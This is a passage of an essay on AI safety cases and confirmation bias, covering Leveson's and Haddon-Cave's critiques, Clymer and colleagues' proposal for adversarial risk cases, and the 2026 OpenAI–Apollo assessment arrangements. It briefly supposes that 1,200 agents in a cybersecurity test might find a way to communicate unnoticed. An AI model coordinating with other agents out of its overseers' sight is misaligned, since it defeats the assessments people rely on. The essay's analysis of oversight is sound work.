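Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, criticised safety cases in 2011 on the grounds that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. As Clymer and colleagues summarise her argument, safety cases often leave out important dangers, and assessors may not notice what is missing. Charles Haddon-Cave, a British lawyer, had reached a similar view in his 2009 inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod. The aircraft had a safety case, but the people who compiled it had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway, because Nimrods had been flying for more than thirty years.

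AI developers may be especially prone to this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that AI safety cases mostly justify a system after its developers have built it, whereas engineers in established industries use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. By the time a model is finished, its developer has spent a great deal on it and wants to release it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended safety cases to training, and OpenAI's September guidelines apply them there, so the field has begun to address this objection.

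The usual reply is that critics can at least challenge an assumption that is written down. In the debate sketch, for example, anyone can read that Buhl and colleagues have no evidence for a premise, so researchers know what to work on. Brown-Cohen and colleagues could find and correct the error in their theorem because they had stated its definitions exactly. If a company simply announced that its agent was honest, critics would have no stated assumptions to examine.

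This reply works for stated premises, but Leveson's complaint is mainly about unstated ones. Before July 2026, OpenAI could have produced a tidy argument about each agent in its cybersecurity test without mentioning that 1,200 of them might find a way to communicate. A ledger that carefully lists eight assumptions can even make a missing ninth harder to notice, because it looks complete.

Haddon-Cave wanted to replace safety cases with "risk cases" so that people would concentrate on how a system might fail. Clymer and colleagues recommend having both: the developer argues that the system is safe, a group of outside experts argues that it isn't, and an evaluator hears both sides and decides. Clymer and colleagues also want regulators to fund the outside experts, so that at least as much expert effort goes into the risk case as into the safety case. This is the best available remedy for confirmation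 bias, since it gives somebody a reason to look for what the safety case left out.

The arrangements of 2026 fall short of that. The companies choose their assessors, and Apollo's team of six will test four claims that Apollo and OpenAI agreed on beforehand. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.
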